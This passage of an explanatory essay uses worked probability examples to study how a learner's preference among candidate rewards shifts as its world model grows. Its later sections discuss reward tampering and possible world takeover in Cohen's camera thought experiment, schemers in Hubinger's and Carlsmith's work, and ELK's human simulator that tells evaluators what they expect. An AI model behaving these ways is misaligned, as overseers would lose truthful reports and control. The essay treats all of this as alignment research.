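The size of each expansion matters when there are many of them. Suppose none of the new hypotheses is ever acceptable. If each expansion takes 10% of the total probability, the intended set has 12% of its original probability after twenty expansions and keeps falling towards zero. But if the first expansion takes 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the intended set always keeps at least 81% of its original probability. Expansions shrink like this when a learner works through an infinite list of hypotheses with fixed weights, because the weights have a finite sum and there is less and less left to add.

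Now suppose each expansion moves 10% of the probability from existing rewards to new ones, and 30% of the moved probability always goes to acceptable variants. The probability of the intended set then approaches 30%, whatever its starting value.

### Should the old ratios hold?

The philosopher Anna Mahtani pairs her story about the singing tenant with one about a fair coin (*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, 2020). Someone gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. Then she realises that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and tails should clearly stay at 0.5, and part of the lion's probability should move to Stonehenge. But when the guest in the other story thinks of another tenant, the probabilities of the landlord and Bob should keep the same ratio, and "a tenant" should become more probable relative to "the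 landlord". The two cases have the same logical form and the same starting probabilities, so a rule that uses only these can't give the right answer in both.

A robot that thinks of a new acceptable variant faces the same problem, and the variant doesn't always add probability to the acceptable rewards. Suppose the robot has given 0.5 to "clean mug in the cupboard" and 0.5 to "empty table", then realises that the owner may want a clean mug anywhere. If it judged the cupboard version on its own merits, the new version is an extra candidate, like the other tenant, and the acceptable rewards gain probability. But if it started from a survey in which half of all owners cared most about clean mugs, the two versions should share the 0.5, as the lion and Stonehenge do.

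Mahtani's explanation is that people have attitudes to possibilities they haven't consciously considered. A first-time visitor to what looks like communal housing would be only mildly surprised to hear of another tenant, while an old friend of the household would be astonished. The two may assign the same probabilities to the landlord and Bob, but they should react differently to the new possibility. A robot designed to store only the probabilities of its current hypotheses would have no such attitudes to guide its reaction.

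Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, tries to save the ratio rule by having the agent first decide which of its old propositions match which of the new ones. The robot would have to decide whether its old "clean mug" meant a clean mug in the cupboard or a clean mug anywhere. Roussos leaves this choice to the agent but suggests that the agent should disturb its earlier reasoning as little as possible.

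The ratios can also change because a new distinction makes old evidence relevant. Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who wonders whether a foreign-language cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy. She then realizes that the language may be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects easy language, which she associates with thrillers. A thriller becomes more probable relative to a comedy, although she has only refined her possibilities and seen nothing new. Steele and Stefánsson would keep the ratio rule for cases where the new distinction is irrelevant to the old comparison.

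This kind of change can favour the intended reward. A robot that knows nothing about germs may have seen a bottle of disinfectant by the sink without inferring anything from it. Once its world model includes germs, the bottle is evidence that the owner cares about them.

Pettigrew doubts that any strict rule governs how an agent should update when it becomes aware of new possibilities. He applied six standard arguments for Bayesian updating to this case. All six support the same rule for new evidence, but depending on the argument, new possibilities bring no constraint, a modest one, or one that Pettigrew finds implausibly strict.

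If a learner reserves some probability for a catch-all, the hypothesis that the truth is something it hasn't thought of, every expansion becomes a refinement of the catch-all. Suppose the robot gives 0.4 to "clean mug in the cupboard", 0.4 to "empty table" and 0.2 to the catch-all. When it thinks of "clean mug anywhere", it can take 0.05 from the catch-all without lowering the other two probabilities. If the designer would accept a clean mug anywhere, the total probability of the acceptable rewards the robot has thought of rises from 0.4 to 0.45. If we also count the acceptable rewards still in the catch-all, the total doesn't change until new evidence arrives.

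The usual objection is that nobody has a principled way to choose the catch-all's probability. Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that this probability is well defined for someone who can't describe what the catch-all contains. Chloé de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024) defends catch-alls and argues that all growth in awareness is refinement. A robot also faces a practical difficulty, because to update the catch-all's probability on a demonstration, it needs to know how probable the demonstration would be under rewards it hasn't thought of.

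### Many programs compute the same reward

The variants so far have been different reward functions, but many parameterisations (particular programs or settings of network weights) can compute the same reward function. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but said his own arguments had always been about parameterisations.

Hubinger illustrated the difference with his own version of the parody about memorising, in which a learner with a prior over programs sees a finite set of points that lie on a line. He argued that the parody wrongly counts only one way to implement the line. A huge number of programs implement it, since anyone can take the shortest one and add comments or other bits that do nothing.

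As an invented example, suppose there are ten training points and each height takes 8 bits to write down. A program for the line takes 20 bits. A program that stores heights in a table takes 130 bits: 10 for code, 80 for the training points and 40 for five other points, whose heights it can set freely. There are therefore $2^{40}$ such tables.

If every program is exactly 200 bits long, with idle bits filling any unused space, the line leaves 180 bits idle, so $2^{180}$ programs compute it. Each table leaves 70 bits idle, so it has $2^{70}$ programs, and all the tables together have $2^{110}$. The line therefore has $2^{70}$ times as many programs as the tables combined. The tables have fewer programs because they have to store the training points. Their freedom at the other five points doesn't make up the difference, since each bit used to choose a value there replaces an idle bit.

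Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that Hubinger's talk on deceptive alignment had "only one saint", the model that shares its designers' values, which Hubinger compared to Christ. Turner argued that there are uncountably many saints if we count weight settings. Hubinger replied that the talk presented the argument at a very high level. He said there would be countably many saints with infinite strings of bits, and finitely many under the priors he usually prefers, which limit total computation. Turner also asked how anyone could count parameterisations when we know so little about them. Hubinger said he tries to use the most realistic prior that he can still reason about, such as one that favours small circuits or fast programs.

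Turner is right that there isn't just one saint, but idle bits multiply the schemers too. Suppose the shortest program for the intended reward has 30 bits and the shortest for some rival has 25. Among programs of 100 bits, $2^{70}$ compute the intended reward and $2^{75}$ compute the rival. The rival leads by 32 to 1, exactly as it would if each program's probability halved with every bit and there were no padding. In general, if $Z$ is the total weight of all the ways to pad a program, the odds are

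$$\frac{2^{-30}\,Z}{2^{-25}\,Z} = \frac{1}{32}.$$

Padding therefore can't rescue the intended reward. It makes a count of programs equivalent to a preference for short descriptions.

Some of the redundancy in a neural network cancels in the same way. If a layer has ten different units, we can reorder them in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network computes, whatever its goal. But a function that needs only six of the ten units leaves many weights free to vary, so it can have far more weight settings than a function that needs all ten. Only unequal redundancy like this changes the odds between goals, and researchers have to measure it. One of Hubinger's critics similarly argued that "more weight settings scheme than don't" is an empirical claim that could easily be false.

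### When only some states matter

In the labelling example, we can calculate exactly how fast the acceptable variants multiply. The robot had visited four of its eight states, and 16 labellings fitted what it had seen.

Let $T$ be the set of states in which the designer cares about the label, and let $u$ be the number of states in $T$ that the robot hasn't visited. With $N$ states and $m$ visited, $2^{N-m}$ labellings fit. An acceptable one must also match the intended labels in the $u$ remaining states that matter, which leaves $2^{N-m-u}$. If all labellings were equally probable beforehand, the acceptable ones have a total probability of

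$$\frac{2^{N-m-u}}{2^{N-m}} = 2^{-u}.$$

The probability of an acceptable labelling does not depend on the total number of states. Suppose that the four visited states and two others matter, so that $u$ is 2. With eight states, 4 of the 16 labellings are acceptable. With 1,024 states, $2^{1018}$ of the $2^{1020}$ labellings are acceptable. The probability is 1/4 in both cases, but the probability of the exact labelling falls from 1/16 to $2^{-1020}$. The rejoinder is strongest in cases like this, where almost everything the robot has learned to distinguish is irrelevant to the designer.

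A new feature may also divide the states that matter. Suppose the robot learns to notice whether a mug is chipped, which splits every state in two. The six states that were visited or relevant become twelve.

| What the new feature changes | States that matter | Of these, visited | Probability of an acceptable labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as every candidate reward ignores chips | 6 | 4 | 1/4 |
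| The rewards, but the robot will only handle unchipped mugs | 6 | 4 | 1/4 |
| The rewards, and training showed chipped and unchipped mugs | 12 | 8 | 1/16 |
| The rewards, but training showed only unchipped mugs | 12 | 4 | 1/256 |

In the first row, the learner's prior rules out rewards that depend on chips. That is safe only if the designer's reward doesn't depend on them. In the second row, the prior allows such rewards, but the robot will never encounter a chipped mug, so mistakes about chipped mugs do no harm.

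In the last row, further features of the same kind sharply lower the probability. After two, 24 states matter and the robot has visited four, so the probability is about one in a million. After three, it is about one in 18 trillion.

More training helps, but covering a constant share of the states that matter isn't enough. In the third row, the robot has visited two thirds of them, the same share as before the split. If that share stays the same with each new feature, $u$ doubles every time, and the probability falls from 1/4 to 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536. Under this prior, the acceptable variants keep their share only if the number of unvisited states that matter stops growing.

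### Distances between rewards

Most reward functions give numbers rather than labels, so an acceptable variant is naturally defined as any reward within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the intended one. The acceptable rewards then form a ball. Euclidean distance is a poor guide to which rewards are acceptable. As Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*, multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it a long way without changing which policies are better. A reward of tiny numbers is also close to its own negative, which ranks all policies the opposite way.

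Their STARC distances (the name is short for "standardised reward comparison") avoid this by putting both rewards in a standard form first. One way to do so is to choose any policy $\pi$, calculate its value $V^\pi$ under the reward $R$, and replace $R$ with

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right],$$

where the average is over the next state $S'$. Potential shaping changes $R$ and $V^\pi$ by amounts that cancel here, so two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same standard form. Dividing the result by its size removes differences of scale, and the last step is to measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

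The STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that it gives both an upper and a lower bound on regret. An agent that optimises one of two close rewards can't do very badly by the other. If the rewards are far apart, some way of optimising one does badly by the other. Any other distance that gives both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

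An older distance, EPIC, also ignores scale and potential shaping, but it doesn't use the environment's dynamics. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), EPIC gives an upper bound on the difference in performance between the policies that two rewards lead to. Skalse and colleagues object that the bound covers only optimal policies. For the worst-case regret they define, EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound.

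The size of the ball depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Suppose the data leave $d$ dimensions of the reward undetermined, and the learner spreads its probability evenly over a ball of radius 1 around the intended reward. The share within a distance $\varepsilon$ is then

$$\varepsilon^d.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the share is 10% in one dimension, 1% in two dimensions and one in ten billion in ten dimensions. To keep the share at 1%, the designer would have to accept distances of up to 0.63 in ten dimensions and 0.95 in a hundred.

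Standardised rewards all have the same size, so they lie on the surface of a sphere, but the pattern is similar. One STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between two rewards of length 1. If all directions are equally likely, 1% of rewards are within 0.1 of the intended one when the rewards span three dimensions, and about one in 80 million are when they span eleven. Skalse and Abate note that almost all pairs of rewards are roughly at right angles, so a typical alternative is far from the intended reward.

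But $d$ should count only the undetermined dimensions that affect the distance. In the old kitchen, the clean-mug reward with the 30-point refund differs from the plain version by potential shaping, so the STARC distance between them is zero. If the robot knew exactly how an entropy-regularised owner acts there, every reward it couldn't rule out would be at distance zero from the intended one, and even the smallest ball would contain them all. Once the washing machine arrives, the two versions rank policies differently, so the distance is no longer zero. A designer checking whether a variant is acceptable therefore has to calculate the distance using the dynamics of the places where the robot will work.

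*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) makes the same point with a simpler distance for one-step choices. This distance compares two rewards by how much each action loses under them relative to the best available action. A bonus for sunny days doesn't change these losses, so a single ball of any radius covers all the rewards that differ only in their weather bonuses.

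When rewards do differ in ways that affect choices, Dewasurendra considers collections that at most $(A/\varepsilon)^d$ balls of radius $\varepsilon$ can cover, for some constant $A$. A learner that spread its probability evenly over that many balls would give each one $(\varepsilon/A)^d$, so the exponent $d$ appears again. Yet the learner's total loss need not grow nearly so fast. Dewasurendra's algorithm lets many candidate rewards vote on each action and then sees one correct action. Whenever the learner makes a serious mistake, a candidate close to the true reward doubles its weight. A candidate that starts at one in a million can double only about 20 times before it has all the weight there is, which limits the number of serious mistakes. If the most it can lose in one round is 1, the learner loses at most

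$$d(\log_2 A + 3) + 2$$

in total, however many rounds there are.

So a probability that shrinks exponentially with $d$ leads to a loss that grows only in proportion to $d$. No method can avoid that growth in general. If there are $d$ situations with two actions each, and the right action in one gives no information about the others, any learner will on average choose wrongly in half of them the first time. The guarantee also requires a correct demonstration after every choice, and it offers little protection if a single mistake could be disastrous.

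A small ball can also leave out many acceptable variants. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports experiments in which a program repeatedly rewrote reward functions for simulated control tasks. The best reward in each round was compared with the benchmark's own reward using EPIC distance, which is about 0.7 for unrelated rewards. The best rewards did not move closer to the benchmark's over time. The rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on one set of tasks and 0.08 on the other, although it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks. Since distant rewards evidently worked about as well as closer ones, $\varepsilon^d$ may greatly underestimate the acceptable share. But these scores come from the benchmark's own tasks, and two rewards that do equally well there could lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

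### How many mistakes can the designer accept?

The calculation with labels counted a variant as acceptable only if it was right in every state that matters. But a designer may tolerate a few mistakes, and a sensible learner does better than guessing about states it hasn't visited. Both help keep the total probability of the acceptable variants from shrinking as the world model grows.

Suppose 1,000 unvisited states matter and the learner still treats each label as a coin flip. Even if the designer accepts mistakes in up to 10% of the states, the acceptable labellings together have a probability of about one in $10^{161}$. Suppose instead that the learner generalises well, so that a labelling drawn from its posterior is right in each state with probability 0.99, independently of the others. It then has a 0.004% chance of being right in all 1,000 states. But if the designer accepts mistakes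 in up to 2% of the states, the acceptable labellings together have a probability of more than 99%.

If mistakes are independent, then as the number of relevant states grows, the probability of an acceptable reward approaches 1 when the designer tolerates a higher rate of mistakes than the learner makes on average, and 0 when she tolerates a lower rate. The rejoinder can therefore succeed even when a richer world model keeps adding distinctions that matter, if the learner generalises to them well enough.

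Mistakes that come from one wrong idea occur together. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.5 each to "free of germs" and "looks clean". A labelling drawn from its posterior is then either right about every clean-looking mug with germs or wrong about all of them. If those mugs are too numerous or too important for the designer to overlook the mistakes, the acceptable rewards have probability 0.5, whether the robot can distinguish ten such mugs or ten million.

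## Which rewards become simpler to state as the world model improves?

Under a prior that favours short descriptions, a richer world model adds candidate rewards and changes how many bits each reward takes to describe. A rule about germs, for example, takes fewer bits to describe for a robot that already has a concept of germs.

### A floor for short hypotheses

A description-length prior extends the simplicity prior for planner–reward pairs to any hypothesis $h$. It gives $h$ a weight of $2^{-K(h)}$, where $K(h)$ is the length in bits of its shortest description in a fixed language. If no description is the beginning of another, $2^{-K(h)}$ is the chance that fair coin flips spell out that shortest description, so the weights sum to at most 1.

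If a hypothesis $h^*$ of length $K$ predicts the data with certainty, then $P(D \mid h^*) = 1$ and

$$P(h^* \mid D) = \frac{2^{-K}}{\sum_h 2^{-K(h)}\,P(D \mid h)} \ge 2^{-K},$$

since the sum in the denominator is at most 1. A 10-bit hypothesis therefore never falls below about 0.1%, however many longer hypotheses the learner adds. The uniform prior over labellings had no such floor, which is why the intended labelling could fall to $2^{-1020}$.

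A full hypothesis includes a world model, which may take millions of bits to state, and a probability floor of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ is too small to be useful. But rival rewards need a world model too, so the bits for the world model $M$ cancel once the learner is sure of $M$. The probability floor for a reward $R$ that fits the data perfectly is then $2^{-K(R \mid M)}$, where $K(R \mid M)$ is the number of further bits needed to state $R$ for a learner that already has $M$.

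With noisy data, no hypothesis predicts everything with certainty, but the probability of the true hypothesis still has a weaker lower bound. Cohen and colleagues prove that when their agent considers a countable list of hypotheses that includes the truth, the posterior probability of the truth almost surely stays above some positive number forever. By a standard bound, the chance that it ever drops below a hundredth of its prior value is at most 1%.

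Rivals can still push a reward's probability far down towards its floor. For example, a thousand 30-bit rivals that fit the data have about as much combined weight as one 20-bit reward. The floor also applies only while the reward keeps fitting the data, and its height depends on $K(R \mid M)$, which changes as $M$ improves.

### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. If people send the agent a large reward whenever something about the world satisfies them, it may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

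In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment that assumes we can measure what we want. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a program for the real world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward.

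Two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards equally well. The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number in the camera's picture. If the agent were sure of the distal hypothesis, it would try to make the world better.

The agent can test the hypotheses by putting a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis, so the floor no longer helps. From then on, the agent expects more reward from controlling the picture than from improving the world. Cohen thinks that an agent with long-term aims would then take over the world if it could, so that nobody could interfere with the picture.

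The proximal hypothesis is true of the signal the agent receives, so the agent hasn't reasoned badly, even though its designers wanted it to act on the distal hypothesis.

Whether the agent runs the test depends on its prior. Cohen assumes that a very advanced agent would form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do, that it would plan rationally under uncertainty, and that experiments would sacrifice little reward. He also assumes the agent doesn't initially find the distal hypothesis far more plausible than the proximal one. Suppose the test loses the agent 1 point but would let it gain $G$ points if the proximal hypothesis is true. If the agent gives that hypothesis a probability of 1/5, the test is worthwhile when $G$ is more than 5, but if the probability is $2^{-40}$, $G$ must be more than a trillion.

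Cohen thinks the assumption about the prior fails for an agent that only plays chess. "I get reward when I win at chess" is a short hypothesis. The competing proximal hypothesis has to include planet Earth, a computer that simulates a chess game, and some physical way to change the result the computer reports. This is so much more complex that a rational agent would spend no time on it, and it is hard to see how the agent could test it by making chess moves.

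A robot that learns from demonstrations instead of a reward signal can gain evidence for the distal hypothesis when the mug's owner covers the lens. But it also watches her through sensors, so it can form proximal hypotheses about those sensors. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss inverse reinforcement learning as one way to avoid the problem, but have concerns about it.

### When the camera is in the world model anyway

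A chess agent can work with a world model of only the board. An agent that does useful work among people, cameras and computers has to model all of these, whatever its reward is. Cohen argues in the Hear This Idea interview that such an agent can represent the proximal hypothesis with little added complexity.

As an invented example, suppose a robot with no concept of a camera needs 20 bits to state the clean-mug reward and 60 bits to state the picture reward, 38 of which describe a camera. The odds are $2^{40}$ to 1 in favour of the clean-mug reward, or about a trillion to one. The robot then takes on work that it can't do without understanding cameras, so every world model that still fits its data includes a description of a camera. It now needs only 22 bits to state the picture reward and still needs 20 for the clean-mug reward, so the odds fall to 4 to 1.

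In the original language, the picture hypothesis still takes 60 bits in total, but the clean-mug hypothesis has grown from 20 bits to 58 because it now has to include a description of a camera. The odds of the clean-mug hypothesis over the picture hypothesis fell by a factor of $2^{38}$ because of data about cameras, none of which concerned the owner's wishes.

The camera is only one link in the channel. Cohen notes that reward might also depend on the number that travels down a wire after the character-recognition program has read the picture, and there could be many more hypotheses like this. If five links each give rise to a 22-bit hypothesis, and all of them fit the data, each has a quarter of the weight of the clean-mug reward. The clean-mug reward then has a probability of

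$$\frac{1}{1 + 5 \times \frac{1}{4}} = \frac{4}{9}.$$

It is still the most probable single hypothesis, but it is probably wrong. With 36 such links, its probability would be 10%.

This calculation assumes that every link has its own short name. If the robot describes a link as "number 17 of the 36 parts of the channel", the description also needs bits for the number 17. If the labels for $k$ links are equally long, each takes about $\log_2 k$ bits. All the links together then have only as much weight as a single 22-bit hypothesis, and the clean-mug reward keeps a probability of 80% however finely the robot divides the channel. So new links reduce the probability of the intended reward only if the robot has enough other uses for those links to give them short names.

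Two theorems suggest that designers can't count on a capable agent to remain ignorant of the channel. The first, by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, covers agents that keep their regret low when the environment changes in various ways. According to *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, an observer can use such an agent's choices to reconstruct the causal structure of everything upstream of its utility, which includes the camera if the utility is a number at the end of a wire. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model. Neither theorem concerns description lengths, and an agent that never has to cope with changes to the channel may still leave it out of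 its model, as the chess agent can.

The interviewer raises an objection from Alex Turner and others, who argue that reward isn't what a trained agent wants. On this view, training resembles breeding from the best dog in each litter, and the dogs never learn that anyone is selecting them. Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to discover its goal while acting. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out what counts as success in each one, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. Cohen considers saying that another agent "just wants to win at chess" the same as saying it is convinced that reward comes from winning, which requires an enormous bias in favour of the distal hypothesis.

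### Can designers lengthen the proximal hypothesis?

One of the hosts suggests covering the camera during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. Suppose the trainers press a button to signal this. Cohen points out that the proximal hypothesis would still fit if changed slightly to "the number in the picture, unless someone presses the button". The distal hypothesis stays the same length.

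A single clause about the button covers all ten corrections, so the designers gain a few bits only once. If each correction instead required its own 3-bit exception, ten corrections would add 30 bits, turning odds of 4 to 1 into about 4 billion to 1. Cohen would like research into whether more elaborate versions could make the proximal hypothesis so long that an agent would ignore it.

Another approach is to penalise the memory a hypothesis needs, as Cohen and colleagues did in their earlier paper. Their agent works in a sealed room with a human operator and cares only about reward in the current episode, which ends before the door opens. In one world model the reward is what the operator gives, and in another it is what the computer has stored. Under the second model, the agent might gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later tampers with the computer's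 memory. Both models fit the data if nobody has ever tampered with that memory.

Their prior multiplies a world model's weight by a factor $\beta$, which is below 1, for each extra cell of memory it uses during an episode, but doesn't penalise memory used between episodes. A model in which outside events affect the current episode's reward has to track the outside world during the episode, so it should need more memory. If $\beta$ is $2^{-20}$, two extra cells reduce its weight by a factor of $2^{40}$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually settles on a harmless world model approaches 1. The proof assumes that every harmful model with sufficiently accurate predictions needs more memory than the true one. A very small $\beta$ also favours crude models over the true one, and the agent needs more data to overcome this.

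To test the assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked for the smallest neural network with above-median performance on each of ten standard reinforcement learning tasks. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest layer, which ranged from 8 units for a pendulum with three state dimensions to 1,600 for a walking robot with 24. They call this evidence preliminary. It suggests larger environments take more memory, but the assumption is about modelling the same room with and without the world outside, and they found no existing data on that.

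### Internalising a goal or pointing to it

The lengths so far have been for simple rewards. People's wishes may be far more complicated than "the mug is clean", and a prior that favours short descriptions seems to heavily penalise a complicated reward. A learner with a good world model can avoid this penalty, because if it has already modelled people's wishes, it doesn't have to write them out again.

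In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues consider a trained network that searches for plans to achieve an objective of its own. They describe two ways the network can acquire information about the objective its trainers reward. It can internalise the objective, so that training writes the whole of it into the network's own goal. Or it can model the objective as a fact about the world. Its goal may then "point to" that fact, or the network may have an unrelated goal and use what it knows about the objective to do well in training.

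Hubinger and colleagues argue that pointing to a goal in the world model may take a shorter description than internalising the goal, because the environment supplies the details. Suppose the owner's wishes about her kitchen take 500 bits to write out. A robot that has learned them by watching her might need only 25 bits to pick out "what the owner wants". If each extra bit halves a reward's probability, the better world model makes the intended reward $2^{475}$ times as probable as it would be if the robot had to write the wishes out.

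But the robot can point to other things just as easily, such as what the owner will say she wants or what she will reward. These may match her wishes in every situation the robot has met.

A goal takes more description when the learner has no concept of it to refer to, as human evolution shows. Early humans couldn't learn about DNA from their senses, so for them to care about spreading their genes, evolution would have had to build in a model of DNA. Wanting food and avoiding pain took much less description because they relate directly to what people sense. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith makes a related comparison between humans, who had no concept of genetic fitness for most of their history, and a network whose world model includes its own training, which already has the concepts for the intended goal and its main alternatives.

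Hubinger and colleagues still expect that in most cases several unintended objectives will be simpler than any intended one, because there are more of them. If the intended objective takes $K$ bits, there may be nearly $2^K$ shorter descriptions. Trainers would need to find situations in which each shorter objective leads to worse behaviour, although one situation can expose many at once.

Pointing also requires computation that description length doesn't measure, because the network has to work out what the objective requires every time it acts. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes and avoids stubbing its toe because an injury would slightly lower its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child that dislikes pain can skip that calculation. In a more complex environment, a proxy like this saves more calculation, and there are more proxies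 to choose from. So a richer world can favour proxies if training favours fast computation as well as short descriptions.

### What does a pointer cost?

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith roughly estimates how many parameters a network needs to point to a concept in its world model. If the world model contained $2^{50}$ concepts, pointing to a typical one would take at most about 50 bits, which is enough to give every concept its own label. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network. On this estimate, the difference in length between two goals is tiny compared with everything else the network has to store.

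For a Bayesian learner with a description-length prior, however, a difference of 50 bits changes the odds by a factor of about $10^{15}$, regardless of the size of the rest of the model. Whether the estimate is reassuring or alarming therefore depends on whether training doubles the odds for each bit saved or gives such a small saving little weight.

Giving every concept an equally long label also makes the prior uniform again, this time over concepts instead of labellings. Each time the number of concepts doubles, every label grows by one bit and every concept's prior probability halves. An efficient code avoids this by giving shorter labels to concepts that the learner uses more often. If "free of germs" accounts for one in eight of the robot's uses of concepts, its label takes 3 bits, whether the robot has a hundred concepts or a billion. The probability of the intended reward then depends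 on how often the robot uses "free of germs" for other purposes, compared with concepts like "looks clean on camera".

All this assumes that the learner has a separate slot for its goal, which Carlsmith calls "clean" goal-directedness. Belrose and Pope doubt this assumption. Redirecting a "messy" agent, which has no such slot, means changing many habits, so the length of a label understates how much has to change.

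Training changes a network in small steps, so it may reach the goal nearest to the current one rather than the goal with the shortest description. Carlsmith imagines a model that has learned a slightly wrong concept of honesty before it understands its training. Training could then correct the concept or give the model a long-term goal that it pursues by appearing honest. Carlsmith thinks the correction may be at least as small a change, but there are more possible long-term goals, and he leaves open which kind of goal is usually nearest.

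### The direct translator and the human simulator

The same competition arises when people train a machine to answer questions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a predictor, which predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner, which searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of these actions would tamper with the cameras. The predictor may represent the tampering internally even though the predicted video doesn't show it, so the designers train another component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state.

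The intended reporter is a direct translator, which converts what the predictor represents into human terms. But the reporter could instead be a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. If the training questions cover only situations that people understand correctly, both answer every question perfectly. When someone has tampered with the cameras convincingly, only the direct translator reports the tampering.

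Improving the predictor can change both lengths. Suppose that at first its concepts are much like ours and it contains little information about people, so the direct translator takes 40 bits and the human simulator takes 200. Later, the predictor models the world in terms that no human uses, and models people in detail because they appear in the videos. The direct translator now takes 300 bits and the human simulator takes 45. The odds shift from $2^{160}$ to 1 in favour of the direct translator to $2^{255}$ to 1 against it.

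These numbers are invented, but in *ELK prize results* the Alignment Research Center requires any solution to handle the case where the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. One proposal was to reward reporters for answers that are hard to predict or sensitive to changes in the predictor's state, on the theory that a human simulator would answer "no tampering" too consistently. But a human simulator could use the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the situations a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary as required, and it would still be simpler and faster than the direct translator.

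*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Nobody measures sunshine, so the trainers can base their feedback on answers about sunshine only on what they do observe. An agent is robustly capable if it behaves optimally under every change in how the environment works. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training strategy that treats all robustly capable agents alike may produce one that simulates the evaluation instead of reporting its own beliefs, even if every evaluation in training is correct.

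The theorem shows that training isn't certain to produce an honest agent, but it doesn't show that an honest agent is improbable. A training method that favours short descriptions is more likely to produce some robustly capable agents than others, so the result depends on whether honest reporting or simulating the evaluation takes fewer bits to describe.

### When better models help the intended reward

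John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has argued that good world models tend to contain the concepts people use. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he says that abstraction depends mostly on how the world is structured. The world contains chunks whose parts interact a lot with each other and much less with everything else. Wentworth wants to find out whether selection pressure, from evolution or from training, makes a system's internal organisation reflect these chunks.

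The atoms in a mug, for example, affect one another strongly, but someone across the kitchen can predict almost everything of interest from the mug's position, shape and contents. Many different learners should therefore find the concept of a mug useful, and a reward that depends on mugs should then be short for all of them to state.

Wentworth's essay "Alignment by Default" (2020) applies this idea to human values. If they are a natural abstraction too, a system trained only to predict the world may learn a concept of them before anyone tries to give it a goal. Further training with even a rough proxy for human values might then be enough to select that existing concept.

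In the earlier camera example, the robot started with the concept of a mug and later learned about cameras. A neural network may learn in the reverse order, starting with only images. Suppose it needs 80 bits to define a picture of a clean mug and 200 to define a clean mug itself, because it has to build the idea of an object from scratch. Learning about objects would then make the intended reward much simpler to state.

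| What the world model contains | Clean mug | Picture of a clean mug | Odds for the clean mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, but no cameras | 20 bits | 60 bits | $2^{40}$ to 1 |
| Images, but no objects | 200 bits | 80 bits | 1 to $2^{120}$ |
| Objects and cameras | 20 bits | 22 bits | 4 to 1 |

The learner starts in the first row of the table in Cohen's story and in the second row in Wentworth's, but in both it ends in the last row, with the same world model. The intended reward loses probability in Cohen's story and gains it in Wentworth's.

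Mistakes in the training signal that the learner can predict can easily outweigh a 2-bit advantage for the intended reward. Suppose the designers label 1,000 situations as good or bad and get 1% of them wrong, always for reasons that someone who understands the labellers could foresee. If the learner treats the labels as human values plus random errors, it needs about 81 bits to specify which labels are wrong. If it has a good model of the labellers and treats the labels as whatever they would say, it needs no extra bits. The odds then shift from 4 to 1 for the intended reward to $2^{79}$ to 1 against it, so Wentworth's story works best when the learner doesn't have enough data, or a good enough model of the labellers, to fit their mistakes.

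Wentworth also points out in "The Pointers Problem" (2020) that people care about variables in their own models of the world, and a better model need not contain anything that matches them. Imagine an owner who believes that bad air causes disease and wants her mug free of it. The robot's world model has bacteria, viruses and smells, but no bad air. To serve her purpose, the robot would have to remove the germs, even though a fresh-smelling mug would fit her description. The further the robot's model improves on hers, the more bits it may take to translate her wishes into it.

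The robot could avoid translating her concept by pointing to it inside its model of her mind. But it would then judge mugs as she does and repeat her mistakes, just as the human simulator repeats a person's mistakes when it answers questions.

### How large is the difference in length?

For a distal reward $R_d$ and a proximal rival $R_p$ that fit the data equally well, the odds in favour of the distal one are $2^{\Delta}$, where

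$$\Delta = K(R_p \mid M) - K(R_d \mid M).$$

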